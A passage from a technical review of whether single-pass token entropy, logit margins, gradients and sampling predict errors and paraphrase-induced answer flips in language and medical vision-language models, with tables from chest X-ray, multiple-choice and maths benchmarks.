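| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 0.670 | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.657 | 0.612 |

Even the best method gives a weak warning here. Its AUROC ranges from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.72, barely "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. MedGemma-4B reached only 0.58, although an adapter fine-tuned on the same model reached 0.86 on chest X-rays. The fine-tuning, the yes/no format and the narrower range of images may all have contributed to the gap, and neither study separates their effects. Still, the gap shows that a good AUROC on one task is weak evidence of a good AUROC for the same base model on another.

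The score is similar to entropy, but it uses −ln p for the chosen option alone. On yes/no questions, the two give the same ranking if the model chooses its more probable answer. With more options, their rankings can differ, as they would on the earlier questions A and B. We therefore can't tell from these results exactly how well entropy would have done.

They also don't come from a single pass. Fazla and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and used all ten for every method, including those that need only one. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) notes that averaging a single-pass score over several generations makes it more stable, so one run might have done slightly worse. The comparison is still informative because every method used the same ten answers, and it shows that the token's probability was usually more useful than the number of answers that agreed.

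### Why counting votes loses information

When the answer is a single token, one forward pass gives the exact probability of every option, while sampling only estimates them. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 94% on one question and 99% on another. If we sample ten answers to each, all ten will be "yes" 54% of the time for the first question and 90% of the time for the second. When all ten answers are "yes" for both questions, counting them can't separate the 94% from the 99%.

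Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes such ties more common because it raises the probability of the most likely token. Fazla and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which raises a probability of 94% to 99%, so ten answers to the first question will all agree about 90% of the time. This may be one reason counting votes did worse in their benchmark.

The same problem shows up in text-only tests. *Semantic Energy* (2025) looked at questions on which all the answers sampled from Qwen3-8B had the same meaning. These unanimous answers were wrong 25% of the time on TriviaQA and 44% on CSQA, another question set. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, is always zero on such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. A score based on the raw logits still reached 0.621 on TriviaQA and 0.667 on CSQA. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM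 Routing* (2026) notes that token probabilities can in principle reveal an error the model makes consistently, if the model assigns the wrong answer a low probability.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that token entropy was useless as a warning because its small models gave each token of a short multiple-choice answer a probability above 99.9% even when they were wrong. On one question, a model answered "D" with almost zero entropy, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. The semantic entropy of those samples was 1.92 bits (1.33 nats), high enough to send the question to a larger model, which got it right.

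This example is hard to reconcile with the token probabilities. If "D" had a probability of 99.9% in the distribution that was sampled, three of five samples would be other letters only about once in 100 million tries. A higher temperature could produce such a spread, but it would have to be above 10. The samples probably came from a different prompt or setting, or the entropy was not that of the token that decided the answer. So the example is better evidence that a token-entropy score can fail in practice than that sampling reveals uncertainty missing from the answer token's distribution.

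### The signal is weaker where the model is weaker

In the table of 12 models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.78 with the AUROC of the chosen option's token. Fazla and colleagues found a similar pattern across types of image. Their most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was right on 69% of questions about MRI scans, and its measures of uncertainty also worked best there. On endoscopy and histopathology (tissue samples under a microscope), it was right only about a third of the time, and no method exceeded an AUROC of about 0.6.

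For this model, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.90 across the eight types of image, using the chosen option's token. The same correlation was −0.06 for MedGemma-27B and −0.50 for Molmo-7B, but 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method had a correlation of at least 0.5. Each correlation is based on only eight points, so the individual values are unreliable, but this many positive ones would be surprising if accuracy and AUROC were unrelated.

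AUROC doesn't automatically fall when errors become more common, so the pattern needs another explanation. One possibility is lucky guesses. Suppose a model either has the right answer or picks at random among n options. For every n − 1 random picks that are wrong, one is right by luck. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty could only tell the random picks from the rest, and it would give lucky and unlucky picks the same score. If a is the model's accuracy, the highest possible AUROC is then

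1 − (1 − a) / (2 × a × (n − 1))

With four options, this limit is 0.98 at 90% accuracy, 0.93 at 70%, 0.81 at 47% and 0.68 at 34%, so lucky guesses alone could account for much of the decline. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 0.72 at 47% accuracy and Molmo-7B only 0.49 at 34%, both well below the limit. These models must also have had low entropy on some wrong answers, or high entropy on some correct answers that were not lucky guesses.

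Faulty questions could also have lowered the results. Fazla and colleagues did not independently check that clinicians could answer every question. In cases where models gave no usable answer, they found some images that didn't match the question and some questions too ambiguous to answer. If the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as an error, which makes any measure of uncertainty look worse.

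Whatever the cause, this pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to use entropy to catch errors. A hospital, for example, would most need the warning on images that the model reads badly, where entropy will probably be least reliable. The softmax baseline's results on photographs also fit this pattern, with the AUROC falling from 0.93 to 0.87 as the error rate rose from 5% to 21%. Its text results were less regular, as the classifier for six news subjects had the same AUROC as the one for tweets but a fifth of the error rate.

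### Adding a backward pass

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Grünefeld and colleagues replace repeated runs with a single backward pass, the computation that training uses to find how each weight affects the output. If the weights θ differ only slightly from their trained values θ*, then approximately

p(θ) = p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

where g is the gradient, which lists how strongly p responds to each weight. The variance of p is then gᵀΣg, where Σ describes how uncertain the weights are and how their uncertainties are related. Because they assume equal uncertainty in every direction, they can set Σ to the identity matrix. That leaves the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖², as the estimate.

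They argue that estimating Σ properly would require the training data, which developers of language models rarely release, and that using substitute data can do more harm than good. They tested this on a text classifier whose training data they had. When they used the identity matrix for Σ, the resulting ranking of uncertainties had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the full data. When they estimated Σ from only one group of topics, the correlation was between 0.920 and 0.962.

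On yes/no questions, the gradient of p equals p × (1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. The estimate can therefore be written as

‖g‖² = [p × (1 − p)]² × ‖gradient of the margin‖²

The first factor is smallest for confident answers. At a margin of 5 it is about 1/1,400 of its value at a margin of zero, so the gradient of the margin would have to be 38 times as long to produce the same warning. This method can therefore miss a confident error for much the same reason that entropy does.

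The experiments tested the method on four language models and two text-only benchmarks, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For answers with several tokens, the score is the average over the tokens. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether the answer was correct.

| Score | What it needs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| p × (1 − p) | Forward pass only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient length | Forward and backward pass | 0.52 | 0.55 |
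| Both combined | Forward and backward pass | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | Several sampled answers | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | Several sampled answers and a self-check | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the combined method's performance comes from the forward-pass score, which ranks one-token yes/no answers as entropy does. The backward pass adds a statistically significant 0.03 on TruthfulQA and a statistically insignificant 0.01 on TriviaQA. In the results, only the gradient part is near chance on TriviaQA, although the abstract describes the combined estimate that way.

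Both kinds of sampling did worse than p × (1 − p) on both benchmarks and took far more compute. Not counting the time to generate the original answer, the gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods and P(True). The differences in AUROC are less certain than those in speed, because the standard deviations across models and repeated draws of the data were between 0.03 and 0.09.

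P(True) was the best score on TriviaQA, so extra passes can help if they do more than repeat the question. In P(True), the model checks a proposed answer shown next to several alternatives. P(True) did much worse on TruthfulQA, where a model that has learned a misconception is also likely to approve of it when checking its answer. The gradient method's usefulness also varied by benchmark, so neither method is a safe choice for all kinds of question.

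*The First Token Knows* (2026) applies the same single-pass idea to short factual answers. It compares the entropy of the first token with agreement among sampled answers. It recommends first-token entropy as a low-compute first check that can trigger a search for sources or a human review, but warns against treating the score as a guarantee of correctness.

Errors that reflect common misconceptions remain hard to detect even with more samples. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA. It averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the two groups varied so much that they largely overlapped. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. That activity therefore contained information about correctness that was not apparent from the sampled answers, but using it requires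 access to the model's internals and answers already labeled right or wrong.

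## How well does entropy pick out answers that change with the wording?

Sadanandan and Behzadan gave the fine-tuned MedGemma about five rewordings of each of their 861 PadChest questions. The model changed its answer at least once on 114 questions, or 13.2%. Single-pass entropy predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823, slightly below its AUROC of 0.862 for errors on the same questions.

Flips and errors only partly overlap. The model got 74 of the 861 questions wrong in the original wording, so the 114 questions that flipped include at least 40 that the model first answered correctly, which even a perfect error detector would have missed.

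The flip-prediction result also depends on the quality of the paraphrases.

### The PSF-Med paraphrases

The paraphrases come from the PSF-Med bank, which has 92,856 paraphrases of 26,850 questions. Besides MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, it covers VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from hospitals in Hanoi. Sadanandan and Behzadan instructed a language model to vary the vocabulary, sentence structure, negation, scope and level of detail while keeping the clinical meaning. GPT-5-mini then checked every pair against ten categories of clinical equivalence. The original PSF-Med paper names GPT-4 as the writer of the paraphrases, while the revised entropy study names GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini both wrote and checked the paraphrases, it could misinterpret a medical term the same way each time and miss the error.

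Clinicians have checked only some of the pairs. SAIL Lab, the two researchers' group at the University of New Haven, mentions an audit of 1,200 pairs on its PSF-Med leaderboard. But only 28 of the 861 questions in the flip test have a rewording that a clinician reviewed individually. The audit is therefore stronger evidence for the researchers' method of building the bank than for the particular pairs used to compute the AUROC.

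Faulty paraphrases, which change a question's meaning, could matter a lot. If 8.4% of paraphrases were faulty, matching the rate at which the two model judges disagreed, about a third of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That is more than the 13.2% of questions that flipped. This estimate is pessimistic because disagreement between the judges doesn't prove that a paraphrase is faulty.

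Some kinds of rewording flip answers far more often than others:

| Kind of rewording | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Negation pattern | 39.4% |
| Scope or quantity | 10.4% |
| Sentence structure | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary | 7.7% |
| Level of detail | 7.2% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the rates are 25–35% for negation and 10–15% for sentence structure. Negation is the worst category in both sets of figures, but the name is misleading. One of its examples changes "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", a rewording that contains no negation and should get the same answer.

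The number of negation paraphrases is also hard to explain. Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the judge rejected 93.3% of them, but they also report 16,714 negation paraphrases in the filtered bank. If those were the remaining 6.7%, the language model would have written about 250,000 negation paraphrases, but at five or six per question, it wrote at most about 161,000 paraphrases of all kinds. The two figures must be based on different definitions or different versions of the bank, so some of the 39.4% may be rewordings that change the correct answer.

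Formal language seems to cause some of the flips. The feature that partly explained MedGemma's two answers about pleural effusion is strongly active for formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and nearly inactive for casual ones ("Big heart?"). When it is active, the model is more likely to answer "no". In a test on 158 flips, removing the change in this feature between the two wordings reversed 45% of the shift in margin on average and undid 23 of the flips. The same intervention on 158 pairs with stable answers moved the margin by only 0.03 logits on average. So the feature contributes to many flips but rarely causes one by itself. Of the 158 flips, 94 went from "yes" to "no" and 64 went the other way, a much weaker imbalance than irrelevant text produced in Qwen2-VL.

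Different models also flip on different questions. The average correlation between the flips of two models was only 0.07, so a hospital couldn't use one list of risky questions for every model. A useful warning has to be computed from the model in use, as entropy is.

### The same model at 13%, 42% and 74%

Flip rates for the original MedGemma-4B on PadChest vary widely between sources. SAIL Lab's leaderboard gives 13.4%, counted per pair. An appendix to the PSF-Med paper gives 42.4% for a set of 3,812 questions, apparently counted per question. The revised entropy study gives 74% for its 861 questions, also counted per question.

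Counting per question explains only part of this range. With five paraphrases and a per-pair rate of 13.4%, the per-question rate can be at most 67%, even if no question flips twice. The 74% must therefore also reflect different questions, different paraphrases or a different way of reading the answers. For PSF-Med, the researchers looked for words such as "yes" or "absent" in the model's text and discarded unclear answers such as "possibly". For the entropy study, they compared the "Yes" and "No" logits, which always gives an answer.

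PSF-Med also has data on how the per-question flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases. On MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma-4B flipped on 4.8% of pairs. The last column of the table shows what the per-question rate would be if those flips were independent.

| Paraphrases per question | Questions | Measured flip rate | Rate if flips were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,247 | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 2,018 | 15.1% | 17.9% |
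| 5 | 1,733 | 18.2% | 21.8% |

The measured rates rise more slowly, as expected if flips cluster on certain questions. This matters because entropy computed on the original question can predict flips only if some questions are more prone to them than others.

Newer general-purpose models still flip. In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested several on the 500 hardest questions from each of the three archives. Kimi K3 flipped on 5.7% of pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9.7%, and Claude Opus 5 on 8.4% with thinking off and 9.5% with thinking on. These rates are not comparable with those for the full bank, which has easier questions.

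### How much of the flipping does entropy explain?

The AUROC on PadChest was 0.823 (95% confidence interval 0.778 to 0.864), clearly better than chance. The AUROC on the 196 MIMIC-CXR questions was almost the same, 0.821, but is much less certain. If about 13% of those questions flipped, as on PadChest, there were only about 26 flips, and the margin of error would be around ±0.10.

Flipping questions had about 0.17 nats more entropy than stable ones. Lowering the margin from 3 to 2 raises entropy by about the same amount. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report a p-value below 10⁻²⁷ from a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than the other. The test statistic is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of one flipping and one stable question, so the p-value is not separate evidence. With 114 flipping and 747 stable questions, an AUROC of 0.823 implies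 a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸.

The researchers repeated the test with all five adapters from their ensemble. The AUROC was 0.828 ± 0.021 and hardly depended on which adapter they used, even though the adapters' accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%. Evidently entropy can rank flips well even in a model that is a poor classifier. The researchers warn that a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything rarely flips, and its few flips are easy to rank because they are its least confident answers. A high flip-prediction AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model's answers are accurate.

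The earlier model of flips gives an idea of how good 0.823 is. Suppose the margins are normally distributed around zero, and every paraphrase shifts them by random noise of the same width. We can then choose the width that makes 13.2% of questions flip and calculate the AUROC:

- If the five paraphrases of a question shift its margin independently, the AUROC is about 0.98.
- If all five shift it by the same amount, the AUROC is about 0.85.

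The measured value is lower than both, although its confidence interval includes 0.85. Real paraphrases probably fall between these two cases, so if the noise had equal width, entropy would have predicted flips better than it did. It probably did worse because some wordings cause unusually large shifts, which can overturn confident answers. A different distribution of margins could also explain part of the gap. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't claim that the risk of a flip rises steadily with entropy.

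### Rewordings that may change the correct answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that some paraphrases in the bank change the correct answer. For example, if "Is X present?" becomes "Can you rule out X?", the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". The study counts a flip even when a model correctly changes its answer in such cases.

The researchers checked whether such cases affected the result by using labels in the bank that mark what each rewording does to the question. Simple rules had assigned these labels before any model answered the questions. They first removed rewordings that change the clinical operator, which is what the question asks the model to do with the finding (for example, confirm it or rule it out). Then they also removed rewordings that reverse the question with a negation.

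| Rewordings included | Number | Questions that flip | Flip-prediction AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 (0.778–0.864) |
| Same operator | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 (0.784–0.868) |
| Same operator, no reversal | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 (0.780–0.870) |

The AUROC is almost the same in all three rows, and the researchers conclude that users of the screen don't need to filter rewordings by meaning. But filtering could not have changed the AUROC much here. The two steps removed a fifth of the rewordings, yet only ten questions went from flipping to stable. Even if entropy could not distinguish those ten from stable questions at all, removing them would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.85. The check shows that these ten questions did not produce the result, but it can't show how entropy would perform for a model that flips often on such rewordings.

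The first step removed 750 rewordings, but surprisingly few questions, just seven, had flipped only on those. The rules may have flagged many harmless rewordings. Or the adapter, which the researchers had trained to answer consistently, may often have given the same answer to "Is X present?" and "Can you rule out X?". These questions need opposite answers, so giving the same answer to both would be a mistake, and the flip count would miss it.

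The checks also can't replace paraphrases written by people. Sadanandan and Behzadan list independently written paraphrases as future work, and doctors' wordings might vary more than a language model's. They report a similar AUROC of 0.83 for a second architecture, LLaVA-Rad, after fine-tuning, using the same bank.

### FlipLens, a small model for studying flips

The highest AUROCs for paraphrase flips come from SAIL Lab's *FlipLens*, a small chest X-ray model with 56 megabytes of weights. It combines an existing medical image encoder with a compact language model and answers yes/no questions about 14 findings. The developers made "yes" and "no" equally common for each finding, so a model that ignored the image would be right half the time.

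They trained it on PadChest and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, then tested it on new images from these sources and on two archives it had never seen. FlipLens's model card compares three ways to predict flips:

| Score | Runs needed | AUROC, training sources | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | AUROC, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute margin | 1 | 0.923 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Several | 0.709 | 0.786 | 0.624 |
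| Classifier trained on internal activity | 1, plus training | 0.826 | 0.838 | 0.801 |

Entropy would have the same AUROCs as the absolute margin here. The margin beat both alternatives, including checking whether the model's answers to several paraphrases agree. That check tests for flips directly, but when flips are rare, a few paraphrases will usually all get the same answer, so a question with a margin of 0.2 gets the same score as one with a margin of 5. Voting among sampled answers loses information in the same way.

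The margin may predict flips much better in FlipLens than in the fine-tuned MedGemma because FlipLens flips on only about 5 to 6% of questions and was trained on many wordings. If that training made the shifts in the margin small and fairly even, flips would depend almost entirely on the margin. The equal-width model is consistent with this explanation. At a flip rate of 6%, it predicts an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on whether the paraphrases shift the margin together or independently.

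The wordings may therefore have been unusually easy. In another experiment with the same architecture, the developers trained the model on half of the paraphrases and tested it on 24 held-out wordings. It flipped on 26.6% of questions, compared with 4.8% when it had trained on all the wordings. The flip rates of 5 to 6% suggest that the developers measured the AUROCs on wordings the model had seen in training. A hospital can't train a model on every wording its doctors will use, so 0.97 probably overstates the AUROC it would get.

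In FlipLens, the model flipped on 4.9% of the MIMIC-CXR questions but answered 33% of them wrongly, so most of its wrong answers were stable. Some stable answers may not depend on the image, and the margin doesn't measure that. The 0.974 on MIMIC-CXR is based on only about 22 flips among 450 questions.

### Flips from option order and rounding

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can flip a model's answer, just as paraphrasing can, and it has the advantage of clearly keeping the meaning the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) tested the effect of reordering on 41 open-weight language models and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question.

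Each question was asked several times, with the options moved round by one place each time, until every option had appeared once under every letter. A question counted as flipped if the model chose a different option in any of these orders, even if it always chose the letter A. The predictor was the gap in probability between the top two options in the original order, which takes one forward pass to compute. A small gap predicted flips with a median AUROC of 0.85 across all combinations of model and benchmark.

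Accuracy could explain part of this. Every question that flips gets at least one wrong answer, so with K options and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate can't exceed K × (1 − A). A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. More accurate models did flip much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But the gap between the top two options also predicted flips among questions that the model got wrong in every order. Accuracy is zero on all of those questions, so the gap must provide information that accuracy doesn't.

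Ok and colleagues tested whether the flips come from a preference for certain answer letters. Correcting the probabilities for each model's preferred letters left nearly as many questions flipping as before. Combining the probabilities from one order of the options and its reverse removed about a third of the flips. A fixed letter preference therefore seems to matter less than uncertainty between two options, which is encouraging for a warning based on uncertainty.

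This is strong evidence that one forward pass can predict flips in ordinary text-only models, but it is weaker evidence about paraphrases, because reordering keeps every word of the question and the options, while rewording can introduce terms the model handles less well. The score is also the gap between two options rather than entropy.

Flips can happen even when the input stays the same. In *Precision on Demand*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, from 8 bits to 4. They compared the most probable next token before and after rounding at 36,724 steps of the model's solutions to 150 school maths problems from GSM8K. The token changed at 3.8% of the steps.

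The entropy of the 4-bit model's probabilities predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.959 for the margin between its top two tokens. When Khan and colleagues flagged the most uncertain 15% of steps, they caught 78% of the flips using entropy and 94% using the margin. Entropy here covers the whole vocabulary, so many unlikely tokens can raise it, as the weaker options did for question B. The margin may therefore also be the better warning of paraphrase flips on questions with several possible answers, though this experiment didn't test paraphrases.

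The high AUROCs are to be expected, because rounding mostly changes predictions that were nearly tied, while a paraphrase can also change ones that were not close. They also measure flips in single tokens rather than in answers, and many of these flips are harmless. In one case, after the words "We are told that a candle", the 8-bit model produced a formatting mark and the 4-bit model produced "melts". The study simulated the rounding for only one small model on one benchmark.

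### Rewording in text-only models

For text-only models, the link between confidence and paraphrase flips is less direct. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three language models two-option decisions, such as which patient to treat first or which side should win a court case. They mainly studied framing, which stresses different aspects of the same facts, but also tested plain paraphrases as a baseline. They estimated each option's probability by sampling repeated answers and took the majority answer as the model's decision.

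The study divided flips into large-shift and small-shift groups, with the cutoff at a total change of 0.3 across the two options, or 0.15 in each option's probability. An answer that flips with a smaller shift must have started with a probability below 65%, which for a yes/no question means an entropy above 0.647 nats, or 93% of the maximum. So all the small-shift flips started from answers that were already very uncertain by this measure. Large-shift flips could have started at any level of entropy. For example, the favoured option might have gone from 55% to 35%, or from 95% to 5%.

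| Model | Flips on reworded scenarios | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.4% | 4.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 3.7% | 17.8% |

More than three quarters of the flips in Llama started close to a tie, but we can be sure of this for only about a fifth of those in Mistral and Qwen. Two models with the same flip rate can therefore differ in how many flips entropy would be certain to detect.

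These percentages can't be turned into an AUROC without knowing how many stable answers were also close to a tie, since each of those would be a false alarm. Some of the small-shift flips may also have nothing to do with the paraphrase, because sampling alone can change the majority answer when two options are nearly tied. The AUROCs reported so far for paraphrase flips all come from yes/no questions about chest X-rays, so we can't assume that a general text model would reach 0.82.

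Results were worse for framing, even in Llama. When Hwang and colleagues rewrote scenarios to stress certain values, Llama changed 39.9% of its decisions, and three quarters of those flips had a large shift. Users often phrase questions in a way that favours one answer, so tests with neutral paraphrases may overstate how many flips entropy would catch in practice.

Faghih and colleagues found that the effect of rewording on accuracy depended on the task. On GSM8K, all 13 models were less accurate on average across wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points, so rewording made more answers wrong than it corrected. On TruthfulQA, five models improved slightly and eight got worse.

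Majority votes across all the wordings recovered much of the loss on GSM8K. GPT-3.5, for example, was right on 80.6% of the original questions, 77.3% on average across wordings and 82.1% by majority vote. Its majority answer differed from its original answer on 12.7% of the questions. From these figures we can work out limits on the changes in each direction:

| GPT-3.5 | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
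|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | At most 7% | At most 37% |
| TruthfulQA | At most 15% | At most 18% |

The percentages are shares of the originally correct or originally wrong answers, judged by the majority across wordings. An answer that turned into a refusal also counts as wrong. The true rates could be lower, because some of the differences may be between two wrong answers.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four vision-language systems that read pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

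On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's wrong answers were also less stable than its correct ones. More answers became correct than became wrong, even though GPT-3.5 started with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones. A wrong answer was therefore at least four times as likely to become correct as a correct answer was to become wrong. On TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5 was right about half the time, the same reasoning guarantees only a small difference.

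## Does the signal hold across models and training methods?

Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated their experiment on LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model that combines the language model Vicuna-7B with a CLIP image encoder, whereas MedGemma combines Gemma 3 with SigLIP. They added the same kind of adapter, to layers 14 to 18 of 32, and used the same bank of paraphrases. On PadChest, single-pass entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.799 to 0.861), almost the same as MedGemma's 0.823. That figure covers 732 questions, because the researchers set aside a random 129 for temperature scaling.

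On MIMIC-CXR the AUROC was 0.905, but this test had only 167 questions. If about a fifth of them flipped, as in the first version of the study, the margin of error is around ±0.07, so the difference between the two archives could be due to chance.

The researchers argue that the warning is similarly strong in other models that answer yes or no, but two models are little evidence for this. If entropy worked in only 22% of models, it would still work in both of two randomly chosen models about 5% of the time.

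The researchers also didn't pick these two models at random. They adapted both with the same training method and tested them on the same paraphrases. The replication is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on Gemma or SigLIP, but weak evidence that it holds for models trained in other ways. FlipLens adds little variety, since it uses a small Gemma 3 decoder and a medical version of SigLIP.

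### A model that nearly always answers "yes"

Without the adapter, LLaVA-Rad answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions. Its AUROC for predicting flips was 0.95, far higher than with the adapter. Sadanandan and Behzadan discount this result because the model mostly gave one answer, a problem they warn about.

Entropy can predict paraphrase flips almost perfectly even when a model is right only half the time. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions, half of which should get a "no". Its margin is 4 on 95 questions and 0.5 on the other five, and rewording flips four of those five answers. Among the 384 pairs of one flipping and one stable answer, the flipping answer has higher entropy in 380 and equal entropy in four, which gives an AUROC of 0.995.

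In the first version of the study, unadapted LLaVA-Rad was even more one-sided. It answered "yes" to 99.3% of the questions and flipped on 11 of 732, and entropy predicted those flips with an AUROC of 0.928. Its accuracy was 82.7%, but these figures imply that a model could score about 83% by always answering "yes".

The error-detection AUROC was also very high, at 0.953. If a model always answers "yes", all its errors are on questions whose correct answer is "no", and its least certain answers are those with the lowest margins. The AUROC then measures how well the margin separates "no" questions from "yes" questions. LLaVA-Rad's margins must therefore have contained a lot of information about the right answer, whether from the X-ray or from the wording of the question. A cutoff above zero would have corrected many of its wrong answers.

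The flip-prediction AUROC can't show this, because its calculation doesn't use the correct answers. It is hard to interpret without the flip rate, the share of "yes" answers, and the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

### MedGemma without its adapter

The first version also tested both models with and without the adapter. Many of its numbers changed in the revision, so the comparisons within it are more useful than the individual values. The flip rates are per question.

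| Model and archive | Flip rate, no adapter | AUROC, no adapter | Flip rate, adapter | AUROC, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 0.518 | 20.4% | 0.807 |
| MedGemma, PadChest | 81.7% | 0.593 | 43.5% | 0.711 |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% | 0.881 | 21.8% | 0.878 |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 1.5% | 0.928 | 25.4% | 0.706 |

For unadapted MedGemma, entropy was nearly useless as a warning of flips. Its AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.518, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 98 questions. On PadChest it was 0.593, which is clearly above chance but still a failure on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. The main text of the revised version gives no new AUROC for flip prediction with this model.

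On MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma's flipped answers had an average entropy of only 0.15 nats, equivalent to a margin of about 3.3. The model assigned high probability to many answers that it then reversed. With the adapter, flipped answers averaged 0.59 nats, equivalent to a margin of about 1.

The high flip rate on PadChest partly explains the low AUROC there. In the earlier model of flips, five independent paraphrases flip 82% of questions only if the shifts they cause are larger than most margins. Even fairly confident answers are then at risk, and the AUROC is about 0.77, compared with 0.98 at a flip rate of 13%. The AUROC is lower still if the paraphrases of a question tend to shift its margin in the same direction.

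In the researchers' earlier paper, consistency training greatly reduced the shifts, and small shifts can flip only answers near the decision boundary. The adapter therefore probably helped create the signal in MedGemma.

But in LLaVA-Rad, entropy predicted flips even without this training. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC of entropy was 0.881 before the adapter and 0.878 after it, though judging by the flip rates, this test had only 78 questions, 24 of which flipped without the adapter. On PadChest, the adapter lowered the AUROC, largely because it stopped the model from answering "yes" to everything.

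The FlipLens developers tested the effect of training more directly. According to the model card on AlphaNeural, they trained the same architecture in three ways, eight times each:

| Wordings in training | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every paraphrase | 4.8% | 75.3% |
| One fixed wording | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Style of wording linked to the right answer | 88.4% | 58.1% |

The range of wordings in training can evidently determine whether a model hardly ever flips or nearly always does. The developers give AUROCs only for the released model, which rarely flips. AUROCs for the other two models would show whether the margin is still a useful warning when a model hasn't learned to ignore wording.

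### The adapter and error detection

For unadapted MedGemma, the revised version reports accuracy and the average error rate over all levels of coverage, but not error-detection AUROCs. As we did for the ensemble, we can use the accuracy and average error rate to place entropy on a scale from random abstention (0%) to a perfect ranking of errors (100%).

| MedGemma | Accuracy, PadChest | Ranking, PadChest | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Ranking, MIMIC-CXR |
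|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 78.7% | 83% | 84.7% | 28% |
| Adapter in layers 15–19 | 91.4% | 82% | 80.6% | 77% |
| Adapter in all 34 layers | 66.2% | −9% | 84.2% | 64% |

On PadChest, the adapter made the model much more accurate, but entropy ranked errors equally well without it, so the error signal did not come from the adapter. On MIMIC-CXR, the ranking was much weaker for the unadapted model, but this result is uncertain because there were only about 30 errors.

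On PadChest, when the model had the adapter in all 34 layers, abstaining on its most uncertain answers was slightly worse than abstaining at random. Its calibration was also the worst of the three, with an ECE of 26.9%, compared with 15.9% for the unadapted model and 11.1% for the model with the adapter in layers 15 to 19. Both adapted versions start from the same model, so a good result for one fine-tuned version of a model may not hold for another.

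### Fourteen chat models

For text-only models, the broadest evidence concerns errors rather than flips. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models from seven families on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked every question with two different instructions, almost 600,000 prompts in total. Their main score was the probability of the token for the chosen letter. They also tried that token's raw logit, which OpenAI doesn't provide for its models.

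| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability | AUROC, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 0.551 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 0.580 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
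| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

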